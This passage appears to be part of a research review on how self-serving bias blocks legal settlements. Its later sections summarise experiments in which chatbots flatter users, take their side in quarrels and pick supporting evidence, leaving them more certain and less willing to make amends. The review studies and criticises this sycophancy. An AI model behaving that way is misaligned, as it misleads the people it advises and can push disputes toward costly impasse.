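The pairs without a list also show how much bias people can bring to a dispute before any assistant is involved. Their average gap was about 0.22 of the $100,000 claim, and the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.20. In the builder's case, the average gap was that large only when assistants inflated both sides' estimates. The impasse rate calculated there was 31%, close to the 35% for these pairs, although the fees worked differently and the match is partly luck.

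Babcock and colleagues report that in their earlier work, telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. People who knew about the bias expected to see it in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune. The 1997 result therefore probably came from writing the list, not from the warning that came with it. However, the 1997 study had no group that wrote a list without the warning, so the two may work better together. The note also told each side which way people usually err, and some students may have adjusted their guesses accordingly.

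Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tried a different reminder. In a class exercise, 391 students at two leading American law schools held mock Supreme Court arguments in an insider-trading case. About 50% of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with about 20% of those who argued for the defendant. Most had received their roles no more than 40 minutes before. In the last two semesters, half the students first read a message saying that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message and 31 among those who got their roles in class and didn't see it. This small reduction could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

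More demanding exercises seem to work better. Spamann describes a 2018 study in which Mark Schweizer asked people for a separate probability for each component of a forecast, then showed them what those probabilities implied when combined. The bias disappeared. Like listing weaknesses, this exercise makes people work through parts of the case they would otherwise skip.

### Fairness as well as forecasts

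The settlement condition assumes that people compare an offer with what they expect from a trial. But they may also turn down an offer because they think it is unfair. In the 1993 motorcycle experiment, students showed self-serving bias both in what they expected from a trial and in what they thought was fair, and they seemed to care more about getting a fair settlement than about maximising their expected payoff.

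Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) studied fairness alone in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*. They gave 21 pairs of MBA students the same five-page description of a wage dispute at a steel firm. Before bargaining, each student named the wage that a neutral outsider would consider fair. The average was $10.61 an hour among students playing the union and $10.46 among those playing management. Strikes lasted 7.4 days on average, and each additional day cost both sides more than the last. Every extra ten cents of disagreement about the fair wage was associated with about 1.4 more days on strike.

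An assistant could therefore prevent a settlement without changing a user's forecast. The builder may know that the homeowner's $45,000 offer is more than she can expect from a trial, and still refuse it because her assistant has agreed that he is cheating her. When Claude sided with users against the other party in Anthropic's study, it was closer to judging fairness than to forecasting a result. Researchers who asked users only to estimate their chances of winning would miss the effect of such judgments on settlement.

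In Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, 180 people bargained over teachers' salaries. Half the pairs received a sheet of background facts, some favouring the teachers and some the school board. A separate group had rated the sheet as neutral. Those playing the teachers named a higher fair salary if they had read it ($25,273 against $25,122), while the board's figure did not change significantly. The sheet had no direct effect on the length of strikes, so it may have done little harm. But it moved the two sides' views of a fair salary further apart, so an assistant that explains the law accurately and evenly may not narrow the gap as much as the earlier calculations suggested.

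### How people come to read the same file differently

After the salary negotiations, Thompson and Loewenstein unexpectedly asked participants who had read the background sheet to recall as many facts as they could. On average, they remembered 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other. Participants whose recall favored their own side more also tended to have a more self-serving view of the fair salary, though this link was only marginally significant for the teachers. However, participants rated the facts they recalled for the other side as just as important as those for their own.

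Other evidence suggests that people do weigh arguments in their own favour. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the role-timing experiment and found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the effect on settlement. Thompson and Loewenstein had suggested that both results could be true if readers dismiss an unwelcome fact on first seeing it and later fail to recall it, so that they rate only the facts they remember.

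Wanting to win may not fully explain the bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which the role people received influenced their verdict, and their view of the individual pieces of evidence shifted to fit the verdict. Spamann cites their point that the bias persists after people have given up the role and no longer have any reason to favour that side. So if an assistant helped to produce a slanted reading of the evidence, a more balanced answer the next day might not undo it.

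### Replications and contrary results

Hippel and Hoeppner's replication is the most direct check on the role-timing result. They ran the experiment in a computer laboratory, and pairs who knew their sides while reading again settled less often. The effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian comparison of the original effect with no effect favoured no effect. They still call the replication successful and attribute the difference to the laboratory's tighter control. That seems generous, because although the direction of the effect held up, the 1995 estimate was probably too large, and estimates from the other small motorcycle experiments may be as well.

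The difference in predictions is better established than the effect on settlement. Spamann found this difference in each of six semesters, among students who had no money at stake and were arguing about a point of law. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to one side or the other of an injury case. They assumed the bias exists on average and studied which people are most prone to it.

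Bargainers can also be optimistic when they have no case file to misread. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson had 63 pairs bargain repeatedly by computer over how to split $2. In some rounds, if they failed to agree, the computer drew the outcome at random from a distribution centred on an even split. Although the participants had seen 100 sample draws, each side on average expected a draw in its own favour. The two sides' expectations differed by about 17 cents when the draws varied little, which was not statistically significant. The difference rose to 35 cents, and was significant, when the draws varied four times as much.

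This suggests that people are more optimistic when the outcome is uncertain, which is one more reason to worry about close cases. In the same experiment, optimistic pairs disagreed more often, while people's attitude to risk had no significant effect on whether they settled. The cost of disagreement had a large effect. Pairs failed to agree in 18% of rounds when that meant losing the whole $2, and in about 60% when it meant only a random draw.

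Some people in disputes are pessimists. Dickinson notes that Clark and Friesen found pessimism in some settings in 2005. Among the pairs who listed the weaknesses of their side in the motorcycle case, the driver expected a larger award than the motorcyclist about as often as the reverse. An encouraging assistant might help a pessimist. A tenant who wrongly thinks her claim is hopeless might accept $200 or never ask for the money, and encouragement would bring her estimate closer to the truth.

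Some experiments find similar effects with other sources of disagreement. Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019) report that when two people's shared history has left one richer than the other, they can form self-serving beliefs about what would be fair in a later dispute and fail to agree as a result. Gaechter and Riedl, who study bargaining over competing claims, argue that people treat a sense of entitlement as a kind of moral property right, which influences them whatever their legal rights are. Neither experiment uses a case file, so the basic finding does not depend on the motorcycle case.

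### How well the results apply to real disputes

The main estimates of how bias affects settlement still come from students who negotiated that one case for half an hour, without lawyers, with a few dollars or some course points at stake. Babcock and colleagues argue that experience would not remove the bias, because a person would have to lose many trials to notice it and could always blame the judges. Most people who represent themselves won't have many trials to learn from, so students may be a fair stand-in for them in this respect, though a poorer one for insurers and large landlords, who see hundreds of similar cases.

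The experiments also leave out many strategic reasons for refusing to settle. A landlord with 200 flats may fight one tenant over a deposit to discourage the others, even if he expects to lose. A lawyer's interests may differ from the client's. So although the experiments show that bias can cause impasse, they can't show what share of real impasses it causes.

Impasse rates in the laboratory could also be too low. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), in *Negotiation Impasses*, reviewed the tasks that researchers use to study failed negotiations and found that these tasks bias people towards agreement. In the motorcycle case, for instance, the two students sit in the same room and lose money every five minutes. A tenant and a landlord who exchange angry emails for three months are under less pressure to settle quickly.

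### What this implies for one-sided advice

None of these experiments gave people an adviser, so applying them to AI assistants requires inference. People in a dispute seem to neglect the evidence against them unless something makes them consider it, and when they do, the two sides' estimates move closer together. An adviser that supplies only supporting arguments would add to the evidence they already favour and do nothing to make them consider the rest.

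The added harm could be large. If people start with the bias of the students who made no list, and a trial costs each side $15,000, as in the builder's case, the same method as before implies that about 34% of disputes would end in impasse without assistants. Inflating one side's estimate by 0.10 would raise that to about 54%, and inflating both sides' estimates by that amount would raise it to a little over 70%. These figures probably overstate the harm, since the calculation uses the students' measured bias without adjustment and adds all of the inflation to it.

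The most doubtful assumption is that hearing more arguments for their own side would make litigants more biased. People may already come up with most of these arguments themselves, so hearing them again from an assistant would change little. The 1997 study showed that making people look for weaknesses in their own case reduces bias, but it didn't show that giving them more strengths would increase it. Testing this would require a third group whose members received extra arguments for their own side before they guessed the award.

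An assistant could instead ask its user for the weaknesses in the case, much like the 1997 note. If it also raised the user's confidence in the same conversation, the two effects would counteract each other, and the experiments don't show which would be stronger.

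## Field evidence on negotiators, lawyers and other human advisers

Students who bargain for half an hour may be more easily biased than people who negotiate for a living. People in real disputes can also ask other people for advice, and that advice is the baseline for judging an AI assistant's effect. An assistant that flatters a tenant by telling her that her case is strong adds little if her brother would have said the same, but it could add a great deal if she would otherwise have seen a lawyer who lowered her hopes.

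### How unions and school boards chose their comparisons

When a school board and a teachers' union negotiate pay, both can point to salaries in comparable districts nearby, but which districts are comparable is a matter of judgement. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, examined whether this choice helps explain strikes in Pennsylvania. According to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, the researchers wrote to every school board president and teachers' union head in the state, asking which nearby towns were comparable to their own. Board presidents consistently listed towns where teachers earned less, and union heads listed towns where they earned more. The researchers then compared the answers with negotiation records and found that strikes were more common where salaries on the union's list exceeded those on the board's by a wider margin.

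The two sides could reach different figures without saying anything false. Suppose a district has ten similar neighbours, five paying $48,000 and five paying $52,000. If the board cites the first five and the union cites the other five, their estimates of a fair salary will differ by $4,000. An assistant helping a union find "comparable districts that support our claim" could produce an equally selective list of correct figures.

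The survey is weaker evidence of bias than the laboratory forecasts, because a union head who privately thinks a poorer town is comparable has a tactical reason to leave it off the list. Autor raises this problem and adds that a third factor could explain the link with strikes. Years of bad relations, for instance, might produce both one-sided lists and walkouts. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, say the field results demonstrate the bias's impact on strikes, which is more than a survey can establish. The survey does still show the pattern expected from the experiments, among people who were negotiating real salaries.

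Loewenstein also told Scientific American that having people write an essay on the other side's point of view did not reduce the bias, unlike having them list the weaknesses in their own case. So an assistant that explains the landlord's view of a dispute may help a tenant less than one that asks her what is wrong with her claim.

### Expert agents in final-offer arbitration

New Jersey's police officers and firefighters cannot legally strike. Under a 1977 law, if a union and a town could not agree on pay, the dispute went to arbitration. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose a figure between the two sides' proposals. Until 1996, New Jersey's default was final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits an offer and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it.

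Under this system, an overly optimistic side is more likely to lose. Suppose the arbitrator thinks a 4.8% raise is reasonable and picks whichever offer is closer. If the town offers 4% and the union asks for 6%, the town wins. If the town is too hopeful about the arbitrator and offers only 3%, the union's 6% is closer, and the town pays for a raise two percentage points higher than if it had offered 4%.

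For *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (2012), Ashenfelter and Dahl collected the records of 896 such cases from 1978 to 1995. Many unions and towns had hired outside experts, usually lawyers, to prepare and present their case. The table shows how often the arbitrator chose the employer's offer.

| | Union had no agent | Union had an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employer had no agent | 41% | 19% |
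| Employer had an agent | 71% | 45% |

An agent helped when only one side hired one, but when both did, the effects roughly cancelled out (the difference between 41% and 45% is not statistically significant). The two sides therefore faced a prisoner's dilemma, as two users of flattering assistants might. In the mid-1980s a union typically paid about $5,000 in legal fees per case and an employer up to $15,000. A permanent 1% raise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so in a unit of five to ten people it could cover an agent's fees. Both sides hired agents in 31% of cases in 1978 and in 82% by the end of the period.

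These win rates may exaggerate what agents achieved because, as Ashenfelter and Dahl acknowledge, a side with a strong case might have been more willing to pay for an agent. The employers' overall win rate of 39% also does not prove that they were too optimistic. In earlier New Jersey data, Ashenfelter and Bloom found that the arbitrators were impartial and that union bargainers were more averse to risk, which would lead them to make safer offers. But Ashenfelter and Dahl calculate that even a large difference in risk aversion would lower the employers' win rate only from 50% to about 49%.

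Ashenfelter and Dahl gave the first of their two accounts of how agents affected the offers in a 2005 working paper, *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*. Employers with agents offered raises about 0.44 percentage points higher than employers without them, as one would expect if the agents were correcting their clients' optimism. The effect appeared only in the first six years, and there was no similar effect for unions. Ashenfelter and Dahl concluded that agents may have moderated employers' bias early on and later served mainly to sway the arbitrator.

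The published version attributes the early offers to employers' inexperience with a new system and no longer relies on self-serving bias. Employers offered too little because they had not yet learned that a union's agent would move the arbitrator towards the union. Between 1978 and 1981, the two final offers were over 40% further apart when the employer had no agent. After 1981, agents made almost no difference to the gap.

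A biased employer and an ignorant one would both offer too little, so it is hard to tell from the data whether bias or ignorance explains low offers. The difference matters for AI assistants because a chatbot that flatters users can still supply missing information fairly well, but it would make their bias worse.

Experience did help these employers. Among those that had faced a union's agent without hiring one themselves, the losers were 26 percentage points more likely than the winners to hire an agent the next time. They had received a clear result and expected more disputes, whereas a tenant who has only one deposit dispute in her life can't learn this way.

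All the cases in this study had already failed to settle, so Ashenfelter and Dahl could see whether agents brought final offers closer together, but not whether agents had prevented or caused impasse.

### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

Arguing one side seems to be enough to make a person believe in it. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe a study by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin in which first-year law students in a moot court competition argued randomly assigned sides of a closely balanced appeal. On average, students on each side thought the merits favoured their own client. Engel and Glöckner offered students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers 100 euros for accurately predicting the court's ruling, but the reward did not make their predictions less biased.

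Practising lawyers are overconfident too. Stark and Milyavsky cite several studies of real litigation, including one by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in which litigators were more confident than accurate about how their cases would turn out. The researchers also asked lawyers to think about the weaknesses of their own cases, an exercise that had worked well with MBA students, but it did not reduce the lawyers' overconfidence. They suggested that people more deeply invested in a real case may resist such exercises more.

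That result casts serious doubt on listing weaknesses, the most promising remedy from the laboratory. Stark and Milyavsky's own experiment with law students had more mixed results. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in students' predictions of the judgment, even among those who strongly disliked ambiguity, who had been the most biased. But it did not remove the bias in their views of a fair settlement. The exercise may therefore improve forecasts when people have little at stake, but work less well otherwise.

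An overconfident lawyer can still improve a client's forecast. If a client thinks she has an 80% chance of winning, her lawyer thinks 60% and the truth is 50%, moving toward the lawyer's estimate makes her forecast more accurate. If she had started at 50%, the same move would make it less accurate. It remains unclear whether lawyers reduce their clients' bias on balance. Studies that compare lawyers' forecasts with results can't settle this, because that would require the client's forecast before and after the meeting.

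Lawyers have one advantage over the other side when delivering bad news. Negotiators tend to value an offer less simply because their opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. The builder may dismiss $45,000 as an insult when the homeowner proposes it but take it seriously when her own lawyer calls it a good price. An assistant could have the same advantage if it told users what they didn't want to hear.

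### Rejected offers and later verdicts

Forecasts are hard to collect, so Randall Kiser and colleagues (2008) studied decisions instead. They compared the verdicts in about 2,000 California civil trials with the offers each side had turned down. Suppose the builder's last offer to the homeowner was $40,000 and her last demand was $70,000. If the jury awards her nothing, she made a $40,000 error by refusing his offer. If it awards her $100,000, he made a $30,000 error by refusing her demand. If it awards her $55,000, neither made an error, although both have paid for a trial.

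According to Stark and Milyavsky, plaintiffs did worse than the offer they had rejected in 61% of trials, by $43,100 on average. Defendants did worse in 24%, by an average of $1.14 million. That leaves about 15% of trials, in which the verdict fell between the two sides' positions. Neither a lawyer's years of experience nor the ranking of their law school affected how often clients did worse than the offer they had rejected.

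Plaintiffs are not necessarily the more deluded side, because an error in this sense need not have been a bad decision. If the homeowner had offered only $30,000 and the builder had an even chance of winning $100,000, a trial would be worth $35,000 to the builder after costs. She would be right to refuse the offer, but half the time she would win nothing and her refusal would count as an error.

Plaintiffs made errors more often, but defendants' errors were more expensive. Averaged over all trials, plaintiffs' errors cost about $26,000 per trial and defendants' errors about $274,000. Whenever a defendant made an error, the plaintiff had won more than their last demand, and therefore more than the offer they had refused. So plaintiffs as a group received at least $247,000 more per trial than they had been offered, before legal fees. A small number of huge verdicts probably accounts for most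 of this. Most plaintiffs would still have done better to accept the offer, and a plaintiff with only one case can't offset a loss with other plaintiffs' gains.

The method therefore shows that many people turn down offers they later wish they had taken, but not how many of them misjudged their chances. It also leaves out the cost of the trial, which makes refusing look better than it was.

### Why tried cases exaggerate overconfidence

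Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample, so both sides in them will look overconfident even if people in general aren't. In the earlier calculation for the builder and the homeowner, the gap between their estimates averaged zero across all disputes, but only the 7% with a gap above 0.30 went to trial. Among those, the gap averaged 0.39. If both sides' errors are independent and equally large, each side in a tried case overrates its own chances by about 19 percentage points on average.

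A researcher who studied only trials would find strong optimism on both sides even if litigants were unbiased on average, because the pessimists would have settled. If a plaintiff accepts $30,000 for a claim that a jury would have valued at $200,000, no verdict reveals the mistake.

This problem directly affects the rejected-offer figures. It may also affect studies of litigators' forecasts, to the extent that their cases had failed to settle. Experiments that randomly assign people to a side don't have this problem, and they still find the bias. The Pennsylvania survey also largely avoids it, because the researchers wrote to districts throughout the state, not only to those with strikes. The bias is therefore probably real outside the laboratory, but court data alone would overstate it.

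### What human advisers gain or lose by being candid

How an adviser is paid affects what the adviser wants the client to believe. Many American plaintiffs' lawyers work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers. Suppose the builder's lawyer would receive a third and would pay the $15,000 cost of a trial. At a 50% chance of winning $100,000, a trial is worth about $33,300 to the builder, so she should refuse any settlement below $50,000. The trial is worth less than $1,700 to the lawyer, who would earn more from any settlement above $5,000.

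Such a lawyer has a reason to lower the client's hopes once an offer arrives, possibly by too much, but also has a reason to be realistic before taking the case. If this case were certain to go to trial, the expected fee would cover the work only if the chance of winning were at least 45%. The builder therefore learns something about her claim if a lawyer turns her away, and that lawyer has no motive to flatter her. She can't learn the same from whether an assistant agrees to help, because it will help with a hopeless case as readily as with a good one.

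A lawyer paid by the hour has the opposite problem. A settlement ends the work, and a client who is sure of winning will pay for more of it. Lawyers of both kinds also compete for clients, who may prefer the one who sounds most confident at the first meeting. Preference training can make an assistant sycophantic in a similar way, since in both cases people choose between advisers long before they know which was right.

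Several things discourage lawyers from telling clients only what they want to hear. A lawyer who promises a win and loses must face the client afterwards, and may lose referrals. Lawyers who practise in one town meet the same opponents and judges repeatedly, so pressing absurd demands hurts them later. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must give candid advice even when the client won't like it, and must tell the client about settlement offers. But candour about a forecast is hard to enforce, because nobody knows the true chance of winning a particular case. The findings on overconfidence also suggest that a lawyer can give an honest forecast and still be wrong.

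Friends and relatives who give advice have no fee at stake and no duty to be candid. They usually hear one side of the story and want to stay on good terms with the person telling it. Many people who can't afford a lawyer would realistically turn to them if they didn't use an assistant, and an assistant that knows some landlord and tenant law could easily give better advice.

Assistants lack the incentive that lawyers paid by the hour have to prolong a dispute, but they also lack most of what makes a human adviser careful. An assistant advising a tenant doesn't lose a fee if the tenant loses, doesn't have to deal with the landlord's lawyer again next month, and isn't subject to professional discipline. Its developer has a reputation to protect and could in principle check the assistant's forecasts against thousands of results, which no single lawyer could do. But users would have to come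 back and report what the judge decided. Developers can more easily collect feedback such as a thumbs-up, which the tenant gives on reading the answer, months before any hearing.

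## Experiments on how agreeable chatbots change users' judgement

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether it changed her mind. To measure this effect, several research groups have randomly assigned people to assistants that agree with them to different degrees. Their results seem to conflict. Agreeable assistants made people more sure of themselves in most of these experiments, but in the broadest one a sycophantic assistant brought people who disagreed closer together.

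### Quarrels between people who know each other

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers, whose rate was 39%. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that all 2,000 writers were in the wrong, but the models on average sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

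Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a single reply that endorsed their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that supported or criticised their actions. Afterwards they rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows how the agreeable assistant changed these ratings compared with the critical one.

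| | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment (804 people) | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment (801 people) | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel (800 people) | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, possibly because people had already made up their minds about them, but a full point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one short conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

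Participants in these experiments didn't forecast a judgment or consider an offer of money, so the results are more relevant to people's sense of fairness than to their estimates of winning. Fairness can still matter for settlement, since the students in the motorcycle case seemed to care more about a fair deal than about their expected payoff. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. A tenant who gets such replies hears little about what the landlord might argue, even though thinking about the weaknesses in their own case narrowed the gap between the MBA students' estimates.

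### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, that measured certainty more directly. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people talked briefly to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an assistant instructed to validate their view, some with one instructed to question it, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

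The validating assistant made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the questioning one made them less so. People also rated themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to the validating assistant. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that the assistant with no special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. A tenant would use an assistant most like this one, so the result is a serious reason to doubt that everyday sycophancy inflates estimates by much.

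In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested facts and validation separately, with some assistants giving facts on one side of the question and others only agreeing or disagreeing. The one-sided facts explained why users' views became more extreme and certain, while the validation explained how much they enjoyed the conversation. If this carries over to disputes, giving the tenant five accurate points in her favour would inflate her estimate more than telling her she is right to be angry.

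### How agreement raises certainty without adding knowledge

Batista and Griffiths explain how true but selected facts can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly. In their model, a user sees some initial evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells it to an assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores the hypothesis and returns evidence drawn from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one returns the kind of evidence the user would see if the hypothesis were true. The user can't tell which kind of assistant she is using and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule in both cases.

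Suppose a tenant's claim is either strong or weak. If it is strong, 70% of the relevant points favour her, and if it is weak, 30% do. After reading her lease, she thinks there is a 60% chance that her claim is strong, or odds of 3 to 2. Each point in her favour multiplies those odds by 7/3, and each point against her divides them by 7/3.

If her claim is in fact weak, an unbiased assistant would typically give her three points in her favor and seven against, and she would put the chance that her claim is strong at about 5%. If she first tells a sycophantic assistant that she thinks her claim is strong, it picks points as if that were true, typically seven for her and three against, and she ends up 98% sure that her claim is strong. She would have reached the same 98% if it really had been strong, so her new confidence is not evidence about her claim.

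Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users doesn't change. In their model, the probability that people state a hypothesis equals their belief in it. Out of 100 tenants in this position, 60 would tell the assistant that their claim is strong and 40 that it is weak. If the assistant then gives each tenant one point, 54 hear something favourable and rise to 78%, while 46 hear something unfavourable and fall to 39%. People have become more certain in both directions, but the average is still 60%, so as a group they are no nearer the truth.

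People in a dispute probably behave differently, because nearly all of them will describe their own case as strong. If all 100 tenants do so, 70 hear a favourable point and 30 an unfavourable one, and their average belief rises from 60% to 66%. The landlords' beliefs move the other way for the same reason. So in a dispute, the process that Batista and Griffiths describe would widen the estimate gap as well as make each side more certain.

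Batista and Griffiths told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to work out what it was. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received new sequences from GPT-5.1. All the sequences obeyed the true rule, but the researchers varied how the assistant chose them.

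| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A person who guessed "goes up by two" and then saw 8-10-12 learned nothing but felt more confident. The assistant without instructions had much the same effect as the one that Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm guesses. Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they lost confidence in their wrong answers. That loss of confidence alone could help in a dispute, since a tenant who realises she can't tell who would win has a reason to consider a settlement offer.

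The experiment has some weaknesses. More people dropped out of the random-sequence group before their final rating (16%) than out of the group that saw confirming sequences (2%). The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Nobody worked on the puzzle without an assistant, so the results don't show whether the default assistant was worse than no assistant. An abstract puzzle lacks the emotions of a dispute, and a person's views about her landlord may be harder to shift than a guess about a puzzle.

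United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model of an ideal reasoner. In this model, a user proposes a hunch, the assistant agrees, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the assistant also endorses. Even a user who reasons ideally could spiral into false confidence this way.

### A sycophantic assistant that narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten of 30 tasks. The tasks included choosing how to invest money, forecasting share prices, estimating a tax bill, giving money to a stranger and judging an economic policy. All 30 came from an earlier study by other researchers, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result.

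For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then decided without help in about a third of the tasks, and in the rest they talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding. The researchers wrote the baseline instructions to make the assistant resemble an ordinary consumer chatbot. In a more sycophantic version, they also told it to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

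The baseline assistant was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet chatting with it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which removed about a fifth of the gap of roughly 1.03 standard deviations seen without a chat. The choices moved closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task showed a marginally significant move apart.

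Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% wrongly predicted that the assistant would drive choices apart. They asked the researchers about sycophancy just before asking for the prediction, which may have encouraged that answer. Even so, such a common mistake suggests that intuition is a poor guide to the effects of sycophancy.

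The assistant probably narrowed disagreement because it gave people useful information along with the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, people were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate after the baseline chat. Their choices also moved closer together when the assistant stated more facts and when a larger share of its arguments went against their leaning. Extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the narrowing, since longer chats did not bring choices closer together.

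Sycophancy still cancelled out the benefit of the information. In the more sycophantic version, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and nearly all of the convergence disappeared, leaving the two groups' choices about as far apart as they were without a chat.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers compared the agreeable assistant with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a critical one. Suppose people would rate their own rightness at 5 out of 7 with no advice, 5 with an agreeable assistant and 4 with a critical one. The experiment would show a one-point effect even though the agreeable assistant had changed nothing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found it hard to create one because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

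Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that people stayed closer to their original leaning with the more flattering of their two assistants. So, broadly across the experiments, a sycophantic assistant left people surer of their own side than a less sycophantic one did. Conlon and Schwardmann also included a no-chat control, and found that in their tasks people were not better off without an assistant.

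Both questions matter for settlement. With the MBA students' level of bias and the builder's trial costs, the calculated impasse rate was about 34%. If ordinary, sycophantic assistants removed a fifth of the students' average estimate gap, the rate would fall to about 26%. Candid assistants might lower it further, and that further reduction would measure the harm from sycophancy. Court statistics would miss this harm because they would show only that more disputes were settling.

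That calculation assumes that litigants respond like the participants in these tasks, which may not be true for several reasons. One is that Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant received an accurate description of the problem whichever way the user leaned, whereas the tenant and the landlord each write their own. A pilot study in *LexPilot* (2026) asked 16 undergraduates to read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then describe them to a legal assistant from memory, from the plaintiff's side. Law students included 86.6% of the key details about the points in dispute, and the others 68.1%. These students had no money at stake and no reason to hide anything. Real plaintiffs may leave out more, and what they leave out is more likely to favour the other side.

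This may also explain why ordinary assistants helped people with the economic tasks but not with the number puzzle. In the economic tasks, the assistant could supply a calculation or a consideration that the user had missed. In the puzzle, people learned about the rule only through the sequences the assistant selected. In a deposit dispute, an assistant can draw on training that covers much of the law, but its only information about the carpet is what the user types. It might therefore help the two sides agree on whether landlords can charge for ordinary wear, but make them disagree more about whether the stain was already there.

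The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues mostly asked people what they thought or intended, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, most of them for real money. Opinions may be easier to change than decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed this first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. A tenant might similarly feel surer of her case after a chat and still accept the $1,000.

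Sycophancy may also do more harm when people's identities are involved, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. A participant choosing how much to save for next week has little pride at stake, unlike one who is asked whether she treated her sister badly. In their own data, moral tasks showed about as much convergence as the others, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But giving money to a stranger doesn't require people to defend their past actions the way a dispute usually does.

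### Whether users can discount flattery

Another reason flattery did so little damage, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, is that people expect it. In their theoretical model, an assistant receives some information about the best choice and slants its report towards the user's leaning. A user who knows how large the slant is can subtract it, so sycophancy misleads only people who underestimate it. For instance, if an assistant always adds ten percentage points to its estimate of a plaintiff's chances, a plaintiff who knows this will read 70% as 60%.

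In practice, few assistants give a number with a constant error. Suppose half of all tenants have good claims, and an assistant tells all of them that they have a strong case, but says the same to 60% of tenants with bad claims. A tenant who knows this and hears that she has a strong case should put the chance that her claim is good at about 63%. If she believes that the assistant says this to only 10% of tenants with bad claims, she will put it at 91%. If the assistant told everyone that they had a strong case, a tenant could avoid being misled by discounting the answer, but she would learn nothing about her claim.

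There is some evidence that people discount an assistant's flattery. Participants who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after the baseline chat than less frequent users did, as one would expect if experience teaches people to allow for flattery. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at asking questions. The more sycophantic assistant also had the effect the theory predicts, because it flattered people more than they were used to and they didn't fully correct for it.

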